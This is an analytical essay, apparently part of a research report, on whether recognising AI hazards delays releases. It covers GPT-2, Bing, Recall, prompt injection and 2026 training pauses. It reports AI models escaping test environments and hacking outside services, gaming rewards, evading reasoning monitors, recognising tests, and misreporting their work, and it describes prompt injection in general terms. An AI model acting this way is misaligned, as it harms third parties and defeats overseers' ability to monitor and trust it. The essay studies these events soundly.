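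### Customers, employees, investors and courts

Customers could delay deployment by refusing to buy. So far they have done the opposite. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they had used AI tools for and compared the answers with its poll of a year earlier:

| Use of AI tools | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics of interest | 37% | 51% |
| Analysing data | 17% | 27% |
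| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
| Never used AI | 33% | 27% |

Distrusting AI doesn't seem to stop people from using it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of Americans must be in both groups. In the October ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Grace's client makes the same kind of choice when hiring the AI lawyer.

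Employees have more leverage, because AI companies struggle to replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days. A revolt on that scale could presumably also hold back a release. But this one was about who ran the company, and many of the employees had a financial interest in its growth.

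Investors can also react quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned. This is only one episode, and the resignation had little to do with dangerous AI, but the losses did follow an interruption to the business. Investors who react like that give a board a reason to keep to its schedule.

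A company that expects courts to make it pay for harm has a reason to test longer, and its insurer can require it to. But after human extinction, no court could award compensation and no insurer would have to pay, so liability gives companies a stronger incentive to prevent small disasters than the largest ones. Responsibility for smaller incidents is also unsettled. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's AI task force, said that developers are responsible when their products do such things, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The response he described was an instruction to Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat, not a lawsuit.

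### Three appeals

The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but they did not. President Biden's executive order that autumn mainly required companies to report on their models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At best, the letter led to less than fifteen months of oversight and no visible delay.

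In October 2025 a second group of prominent signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Unlike the six-month pause, this prohibition had no end date, which makes sense for a hazard that nobody knows how to fix. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a permanent ban, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, but Congress hasn't passed it.

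The third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026. By September, several heads of AI companies were calling for slower progress so that regulation could catch up. Their support matters because they can delay a release without anyone's permission, and some companies did pause work that year. But six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the end of September in which they agreed to safety audits but no limit on speed. The first serious legislative text on pacing was the SAFE AI Act, a bill drafted in December. It would let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds.

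The appeals became more ambitious over these three years, and politicians took them more seriously. It is hard to say how much the appeals themselves caused this, because AI systems also became far more capable and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

### Which government actions can change a date

Congress did very little before the midterms, despite the polls. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump opposed regulation. A day later, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. Neither party was clearly more trusted on AI. In Labow's figures, 23% of voters trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

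The executive branch had moved faster. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before public release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. The same month, a binding federal directive took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline despite the company's objections (Pygas, *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*, 2026). That is the clearest case of a government changing when people could use a model, but because it was an order, it doesn't show what recognizing a risk achieves on its own. The directive also came after release, when a sufficiently dangerous system might already have caused harm.

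Some delays that look like corporate caution may be the result of government pressure. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials were choosing which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. If a company won't serve a customer until officials approve, the customer has to wait whether or not the request is legally binding.

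The September accord is weaker. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check those controls, hire independent auditors and create an independent oversight committee. Trump called the accord morally binding. The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor who finds a serious flaw might persuade a board to wait, but these terms don't require the company to delay a release until the auditor is satisfied.

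Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has until about 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and the consequences of excessive regulation. Clayton has said the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, but that the government shouldn't hold developers back. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Democrats who doubt the task force will produce enforceable protections.

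The bills now before Congress could change release dates directly. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before internal or external deployment |
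| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Each advanced model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that covers internal use, where some of the danger may arise. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

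The bill is unlikely to pass quickly. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Public opinion makes some of those votes easier to win, since 54% of Republicans in Labow's survey also think AI is moving too fast. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable is campaigning for a halt to all frontier development, expects that when resistance to regulation breaks, it will "break dramatically". If he is right, resistance could be much weaker next year than it has been for the past three.

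States can act without Congress. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company might delay a model to avoid breaking its own published rules, but the law doesn't require state approval before release. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a state that did require approval could affect release dates nationwide if companies were unwilling to give up its market.

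### Releases also cause awareness

Deployment is at least as likely to affect awareness as awareness is to affect deployment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the only large rise in Pew's series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The open letter appeared in the same interval, so the table can't separate their effects. But the letter was a response to systems that companies had already built, and many people took an interest in it because they had just tried one of those systems.

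Simple comparisons don't show whether public concern slows or speeds up AI deployment, because deployment can also cause concern. Concern and use have both risen since 2021, but they would both rise even if each release alarmed people and their alarm delayed the next release by two months, as long as companies kept releasing models. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Americans are more worried than people in many other countries, and several leading AI companies are based in the United States. Within the United States, adults under 30 are more likely than older people to have used AI and more likely to call it bad for society.

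To measure how public awareness affects when AI is deployed, researchers would need something that changed how worried people were without changing the technology, its profits or the competition. Experiments can do this for individual opinions by showing people randomly chosen headlines, but researchers can't randomly vary how much public worry each AI company faces.

Public alarm about a released AI system comes too late to delay its release, though it may delay its successor. If no system follows the first sufficiently dangerous one, people have to learn from weaker systems that AI can be dangerous. But people also come to use those weaker systems in their daily work. Half of Americans now use AI to look things up, and the more they depend on it, the more they would lose if the next version were delayed.

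## AI products released with a known, unfixed flaw

The history of a single product can sometimes show how long public worry held back an AI system, which opinion polls can't. Microsoft planned to release Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of everything on a user's screen, on 18 June 2024. After facing criticism over a danger in the feature, it missed that date and made Recall generally available on 25 April 2025, 44 weeks later.

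To measure a delay like this, we need the date the hazard became public and the release date the company had planned before then. If the company never announced a release date, the best substitute is the day it evidently had a finished system. The visible delay is the time between the planned or substitute date and the actual release, and it can be different for selected users than for everyone else. It measures the effect of recognizing the hazard alone only if no order forced the company to wait and nothing else made it late.

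The publicly visible delay can also be shorter than the actual delay. Suppose a company finds a flaw in January and moves its internal launch date from March to June to allow for testing. It then announces the June date and meets it. The public sees no delay, though the flaw delayed the launch by three months. This is most likely with hazards that were already well known when the company made its plans.

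### GPT-2: nine months without a fix

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and gave no date for the rest. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). No law or regulator required the 38-week delay.

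OpenAI did not find a fix in that time. One possible safeguard was software that reliably recognised machine-written text. In August OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. By November its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 100 at 99.99% accuracy.

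OpenAI's view of the danger had changed. It had found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of anyone attempting it. Its partners at Cornell University found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. But other partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Waiting had also become less useful. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that motivated people could reproduce the model whether or not OpenAI released it. In Grace's inequality, q had fallen. Solaiman and colleagues also believe that media attention to GPT-2 caused much of the online talk about misusing it, so publicising the hazard may have briefly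 made it a little worse.

The GPT-2 case is hard to apply to a company with a product to sell, because OpenAI was giving the model away and lost no sales by waiting. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers dismissed the exercise as a publicity stunt, in which case OpenAI gained from the delay.

### Bing: a warning and no delay

Microsoft launched a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. A month earlier, Reuters' *Microsoft aims for AI-powered version of Bing* (2023) had relayed a report that Microsoft hoped to challenge Google and could launch before the end of March. The launch came well before that date, so there was no visible delay.

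On 23 November 2022, 11 weeks before the new Bing launched, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Sydney had apparently insulted the user and said that nobody would believe a complaint about it. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. But the forum post doesn't show that anyone senior knew about the problem, and the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed baffled.

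OpenAI, which supplied the technology, is better evidence of recognition. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to slow down because an inadequately trained chatbot might behave strangely. Microsoft went ahead. (It declined to comment on the report.)

Within days of the launch, Bing told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had been testing earlier versions outside the lab, in India, since late 2020.

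Microsoft kept the chatbot available but limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, because long conversations confused the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges. By some point in March, the limits had risen to ten and 120, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*.

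### Italy: what an order did

The same spring, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response to a regulator's order, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A data breach on 20 March 2023 had involved ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

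The authority offered to suspend its order if OpenAI adopted a set of measures by 30 April (Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*). OpenAI restored the service in Italy at the end of that month, after about four weeks. The order came four months after ChatGPT's launch, so it interrupted deployment in one country but did not delay the launch.

The suspension lasted only four weeks partly because the authority could list the changes it wanted. OpenAI had to change how it handled personal data, which it knew how to do. If a regulator suspended a product until someone solved an open research problem, the suspension could last for years.

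The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). The suspension had already had its effect three years earlier.

### Recall: a postponement and a partial fix

Microsoft introduced Recall on 20 May 2024, less than a month before its planned release. Recall takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. Security experts objected that the snapshots would also be very valuable to a thief.

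Microsoft first tried to keep to its release date. On 7 June it announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to prove their identity to see the record, and that it would add encryption. Six days later it postponed the general release, according to an addition to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). It said volunteer testers would get Recall within weeks, and later promised it for October. They got it on 22 November, when Microsoft published *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

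Recall spent 22 weeks of its 44-week delay in redesign and the other 22 with testers. Microsoft says it usually gathers feedback from these testers before a wide release. If so, half of the delay restored a normal step that the original plan had skipped. The delay also cost Microsoft fairly little, because it could still sell the new computers in June without Recall.

Recall's general release kept the June changes and processed snapshots in a protected area of the computer's memory, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025). But some experts still considered Recall unsafe. Eleven days before the release, the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged administrators to disable it, GeekWire (2026) reports.

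A year later the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that malicious software could still extract everything Recall had logged, according to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026). Microsoft replied that this was expected behaviour, not a vulnerability (Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*). The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what Recall should protect against once a computer is infected. In such a disagreement, a company can truthfully say that it waited until it had fixed the problem as it defined it.

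### Prompt injection: four years and no solution

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading email, visiting websites or filling in forms. To do this, it has to read text that other people wrote. Prompt injection uses such text to redirect the agent. A user might ask for a summary of a web page, and the agent might instead follow instructions in the page that are hidden from the user, who may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

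The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The flaw already affected Microsoft's Bing chatbot at its launch, exposing company secrets, according to HKCERT. This embarrassed Microsoft, but an agent with access to somebody's email or bank account can do far more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

There is some secondhand evidence that the risk of prompt injection delayed a product. *Why OpenAI is Delaying AI Agents* (2025), a personal blog post from January, discussed reports that OpenAI had postponed its first general-purpose agent because of this risk. Anthropic already offered a similar agent, which was also prone to prompt injection. OpenAI released its agent, Operator, later that month. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so the delay could have been anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year.

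Prompt injection had been a known problem for three years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, on 21 October 2025. OpenAI told users that its safeguards did not eliminate every risk and that they should monitor what the agent did. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI said little about prompt injection in the launch announcement. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, discussed it in detail the day after the launch.

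OpenAI has openly said that it has no complete solution to prompt injection. Its general explanation of these attacks calls resistance to them "a hard, open problem" (OpenAI). In December 2025 it said that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay, according to Nolan (2025), and that firm guarantees of security were "challenging", as The Decoder reported. Prompt injection is therefore an unusually clear case of a known, unsolved hazard, because the company's own statements show that it understood the problem.

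OpenAI's release of Atlas with an unsolved flaw also counts against the halt assumption, at least for harms well short of catastrophe. If OpenAI had waited for a solution, Atlas would have been 45 weeks late by the end of August 2026, with no foreseeable end to the delay. Under the waiting-time formula, too, a lone developer releases immediately when the risk is bearable and research isn't reducing it.

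Research on prompt injection has still made some progress. OpenAI built an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in its agent, and it trains new versions of the agent to resist whatever the attacker finds. After Atlas launched, the attacker found a new class of attacks on it, and OpenAI issued a security update (OpenAI).

Such improvements can make an agent much safer without solving the problem. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An ordinary software error, by contrast, usually stays fixed once engineers correct it.

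In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* compared the most effective real attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something harmful. The comparison is not very encouraging, because banks have trained their staff to recognise fraud for decades and still lose money to it. They therefore also limit how much any one employee can transfer.

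Advice to agent users has moved in the same direction. In late August 2026, Willison (2026) passed on recommendations to run unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restrict their network access, and keep passwords and private files out of their reach. He later agreed that the incident behind this advice was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent had not obeyed any planted instructions. But the precautions make sense only if agents remain open to manipulation of some kind. Four years after prompt injection got its name, companies sell agents widely and users have to contain the risk.

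### The delays compared

| Release | Hazard public | Planned release | Actual release | Visible delay | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | February 2019 | None announced, but finished by 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 38 weeks | Voluntary choice |
| Bing chatbot | November 2022, on a support forum | Reportedly by the end of March 2023 | 7 February 2023, in preview | None | None |
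| ChatGPT in Italy | 20 March 2023 | Already released | Blocked until the end of April 2023 | About 4 weeks' suspension | Binding order |
| Recall | By early June 2024 | 18 June 2024 | 22 November 2024 for testers, 25 April 2025 for general release | 22 weeks for testers, 44 for general release | Voluntary choice |
| OpenAI's Operator | September 2022 | Not public | January 2025 | Unknown | Reportedly a voluntary choice |
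| ChatGPT Atlas | September 2022 | Not public | 21 October 2025 | None visible | None known |

The two long voluntary delays, for GPT-2 and Recall, did little commercial harm to the companies. Microsoft was competing with Google when it released the Bing chatbot, and there was no visible delay. This fits the theory that companies delay less when they are racing a competitor, but with so few cases it could easily be a coincidence. The hazards also differed, and a company might well fear the theft of users' screenshots more than a rude chatbot.

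The table also leaves out products that were never released. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 and meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. He wrote about his decision, but a company that drops a product usually has no reason to announce it. If three out of ten flawed products are never released and the other seven arrive on time, someone who looks only at releases will conclude that the flaws caused no delay.

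Planned release dates are often just as hard to find. Recall is the only case here in which the company publicly named a day and then missed it. Bing's date came from two unnamed people who spoke to a news site. The plan for Atlas may already have included months of work on prompt injection, and OpenAI says it began building defences long before the launch. The entry "none visible" therefore doesn't rule out a substantial delay.

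Companies also postpone products for reasons unrelated to hazards. Microsoft's testers couldn't use Recall on computers with AMD and Intel chips until 6 December, two weeks after the first test version, so ordinary engineering may account for some of the 44 weeks. Recall was also unavailable in the European Economic Area at its general release (Neowin's *Windows 11's flagship AI feature is now publicly available* (2025)), which may have had more to do with European regulation than with the security flaw. Companies have some incentive to attribute a delay to caution, because that sounds better than saying the product wasn't ready.

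### Restrictions and warnings in place of delay

Every company here restricted its product, and for Bing and Atlas the restrictions seem to have largely replaced a delay. A restriction lets a company keep its launch date and early customers while it works on the flaw. Bing's limit on long conversations worked rather well because long conversations caused the problem.

It is hard to restrict an agent without making it less useful. Atlas users can run the agent logged out of their accounts, which prevents it from misusing them, but then it can't answer their email or manage their orders. People who want the agent to do these tasks have to accept the risk that it will misuse their accounts.

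Warnings are an even weaker safeguard. When Atlas launched, Willison thought the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. But people use agents largely to avoid doing the work themselves, and many will presumably stop watching after a week without problems. Warnings also reach only the user. If an agent leaks the user's emails, it exposes everyone who wrote to them, and those people never agreed to the risk.

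Limited access to a model may not last. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers in 2022, and then someone leaked the model 12 days later.

Restricting a product instead of delaying it is safest when the company can still tighten the restrictions or withdraw the product after release. Microsoft ran Bing on its own servers, so it could limit the chatbot for everyone within weeks of the launch. In 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, soon after users got it to produce racist messages. OpenAI could not restrict or withdraw GPT-2 once it had published the full model, because anyone could keep a copy. That may be partly why it waited nine months to publish a model far weaker than the one it later offered through a browser.

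## The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it mainly feared a flood of fake text, and it had no product to sell. By 2026 the strongest AI models could break into well-protected computers on their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same business customers. Both companies still paused some of their work and withheld some models. As far as anyone has reported, no court or regulator ordered them to, although White House officials were helping to decide who got access to some models. These decisions are therefore the closest anyone has come so far to observing what competing developers do about a serious hazard that they recognise and can't fix.

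The companies faced two such hazards. People might use the models to attack computer systems, or the models might attack systems without permission while pursuing some other task.

### Anthropic's spring

In early April, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It gave access to selected partners instead. In June, the company began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. If Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos, the public waited about two months.

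Added safeguards seem to have ended the wait. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic generally releases its models with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited work such as writing malicious software. A sister model, Claude Mythos 5, runs without the cyber safeguards and is available only to partners. Anthropic had restricted who could use the dangerous ability without removing it.

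Anthropic also slowed down in ways customers couldn't see. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

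The freeze did not show up as a missed release date, and Anthropic described it publicly only at the end of August. The company doesn't say whether the freeze delayed any particular model. If it did, comparing announced release dates with actual ones would not reveal the delay.

### Four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

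By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organisations and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had paused when it suspected that the model was dangerous and had used the time to build safeguards, but it did not extend the pause when it confirmed the danger.

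The announcement came 27 days before the release, but the actual delay could be shorter or longer. Astra was still in development on 7 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that its release date was unclear. OpenAI may have been planning to launch it in September anyway. But it had already paused some of Astra's training in the summer, so the delay may have begun earlier. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release, which at least suggests that there was a delay and that OpenAI chose it.

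OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defences besides the model's own refusals, but as with prompt injection, a persistent attacker may still get through.

Astra also seemed less likely to attack anything on its own initiative. In tests based on an earlier incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. By this measure Sol, which customers already had, was the worse behaved model, though it was also less capable of doing damage. The comparison is less reassuring because the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

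OpenAI held back Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for longer. At first, only a small group of testers could use them, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more people working on cyber defence. Most customers' wait ended in September, but security researchers who needed those abilities had to keep waiting.

### Pausing training

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and a few smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

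OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing power is still needed after a pause ends, so the total delay to OpenAI's work may be longer than two weeks.

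On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three real computer systems without permission after an outside tester mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped internal tests, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test and most of the training were running again. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause.

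OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

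OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access. It justified the restriction partly by "the current state of alignment research", in a passage quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. In other words, the company doesn't yet know how to ensure that the models won't try to leave their training environment, so it has made the environment harder to leave.

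Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September pause began. A company can sell a finished model while it pauses training of that model's successors, so any effect on customers comes months later and is hard to trace.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

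In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This was the year's clearest case of a company withholding a finished or nearly finished product because of how the model behaved rather than how criminals might use it.

OpenAI released a replacement on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Counting from the planned release month, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a new Astra model. If GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out that week anyway, the delay was shorter and customers only missed one version. OpenAI evidently withheld only the larger 6.1 model and still sold the smaller one, since Infobae's *OpenAI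 lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares the new prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI probably hadn't fixed the problem by November. According to the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Faulty reporting was one of the two problems OpenAI had cited for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, since the comparison is with the older GPT-6, but on this point it was worse than the model customers already had.

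The same report says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI relies on these monitors to catch misbehaviour, but Thezvi thinks they will soon be of little use where they matter most. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's High level for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can help improve AI systems.

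OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2 Astra after testing it on recently disclosed browser flaws. The model took control of the software in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore made the default limits on cyber requests so strict that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. It also set up a central system, Control Room, that monitors what its models do inside the company and can stop them.

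### What ended each wait

| What the company held back | How long | What ended the wait | What customers could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude Mythos, from April | About two months, if Claude Fable 5 counts as the public version | Safeguards, with the less restricted model kept for partners | Earlier Claude models |
| OpenAI's training after the July incident | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Security repairs and more monitoring | GPT-5.6 Sol |
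| Anthropic's riskier training and cyber tests | Several weeks, with some training still paused on 31 August | Security repairs and more monitoring | Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from warning to release | Safeguards and restricted cyber access | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's training from 20 September | 11 days | Security repairs and no internet access | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, but a successor came two and a half to seven weeks after the planned month | A new model with mixed test results | GPT-6 Astra and smaller models |

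The companies repaired their test environments, but they did not claim to have solved the problem of models that exceed their instructions. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". By then most of its paused work had resumed.

The length of the pauses also suggests that the companies were waiting for repairs. If safety research halved the risk from misalignment every four months, which is very optimistic, two weeks of research would remove about 8% of the risk. If the risk halved every seven years, two weeks would remove 0.4%. Nobody would stop an expensive training run for that. But two weeks can be long enough to disconnect a laboratory from the internet and install better monitors, and a company can tell when that work is finished.

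Wei Dai's halt assumption is that leaders will wait until a visible problem appears solved. In 2026 they seem to have waited until they thought they could contain it, which is a weaker form of caution. Waiting for containment may be sensible while containment works, but it would produce a long delay only if a company came to believe it could not contain its next model at all.

### Were the companies acting on the hazard?

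Security experts and AI researchers had warned about both hazards for years, but most of the training pauses came within weeks of a model breaking into someone's computers. An incident like that raises a company's legal risk, exposes weaknesses in its security, attracts reporters and changes what its leaders believe, so it is hard to tell which of these made the company pause.

Legal exposure may partly explain the pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and any of them might sue. A company that feared lawsuits would first stop whatever was reaching other people's systems, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But OpenAI slowed down Astra because of test results, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's April freeze also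 came months before it disclosed any break-in.

Limited computing capacity seems a weaker explanation, though a training pause does free chips to serve customers. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra, and a company severely short of chips would be unlikely to encourage more use. But the lower price might only reflect a more efficient model, and none of this shows how busy OpenAI's chips were in July.

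A desire for publicity might explain the companies' statements better than it explains the pauses. Calling a model critically dangerous also advertises its power to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the work had resumed. Companies seeking publicity would presumably have announced the pauses when they began, and these companies also had to explain that their models had hacked outsiders.

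There is some secondhand evidence that researchers were alarmed. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the laboratories were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). For GPT-6.1 Astra, either concern about safety or ordinary quality control would have led to the same decision. Even a business with no concern about extinction doesn't want an assistant that opens applications without permission and then gives a misleading account of its work.

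The competing explanations lead to different predictions about how leaders would respond to a more dangerous model. If they stopped because they feared losing control, they will probably stop for longer as models get stronger, but if they stopped because their test environments leaked, they may not stop at all once the leaks are fixed.

### Seven weeks in front

In February 2026, just before these events began, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model became too capable for its safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it follows as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

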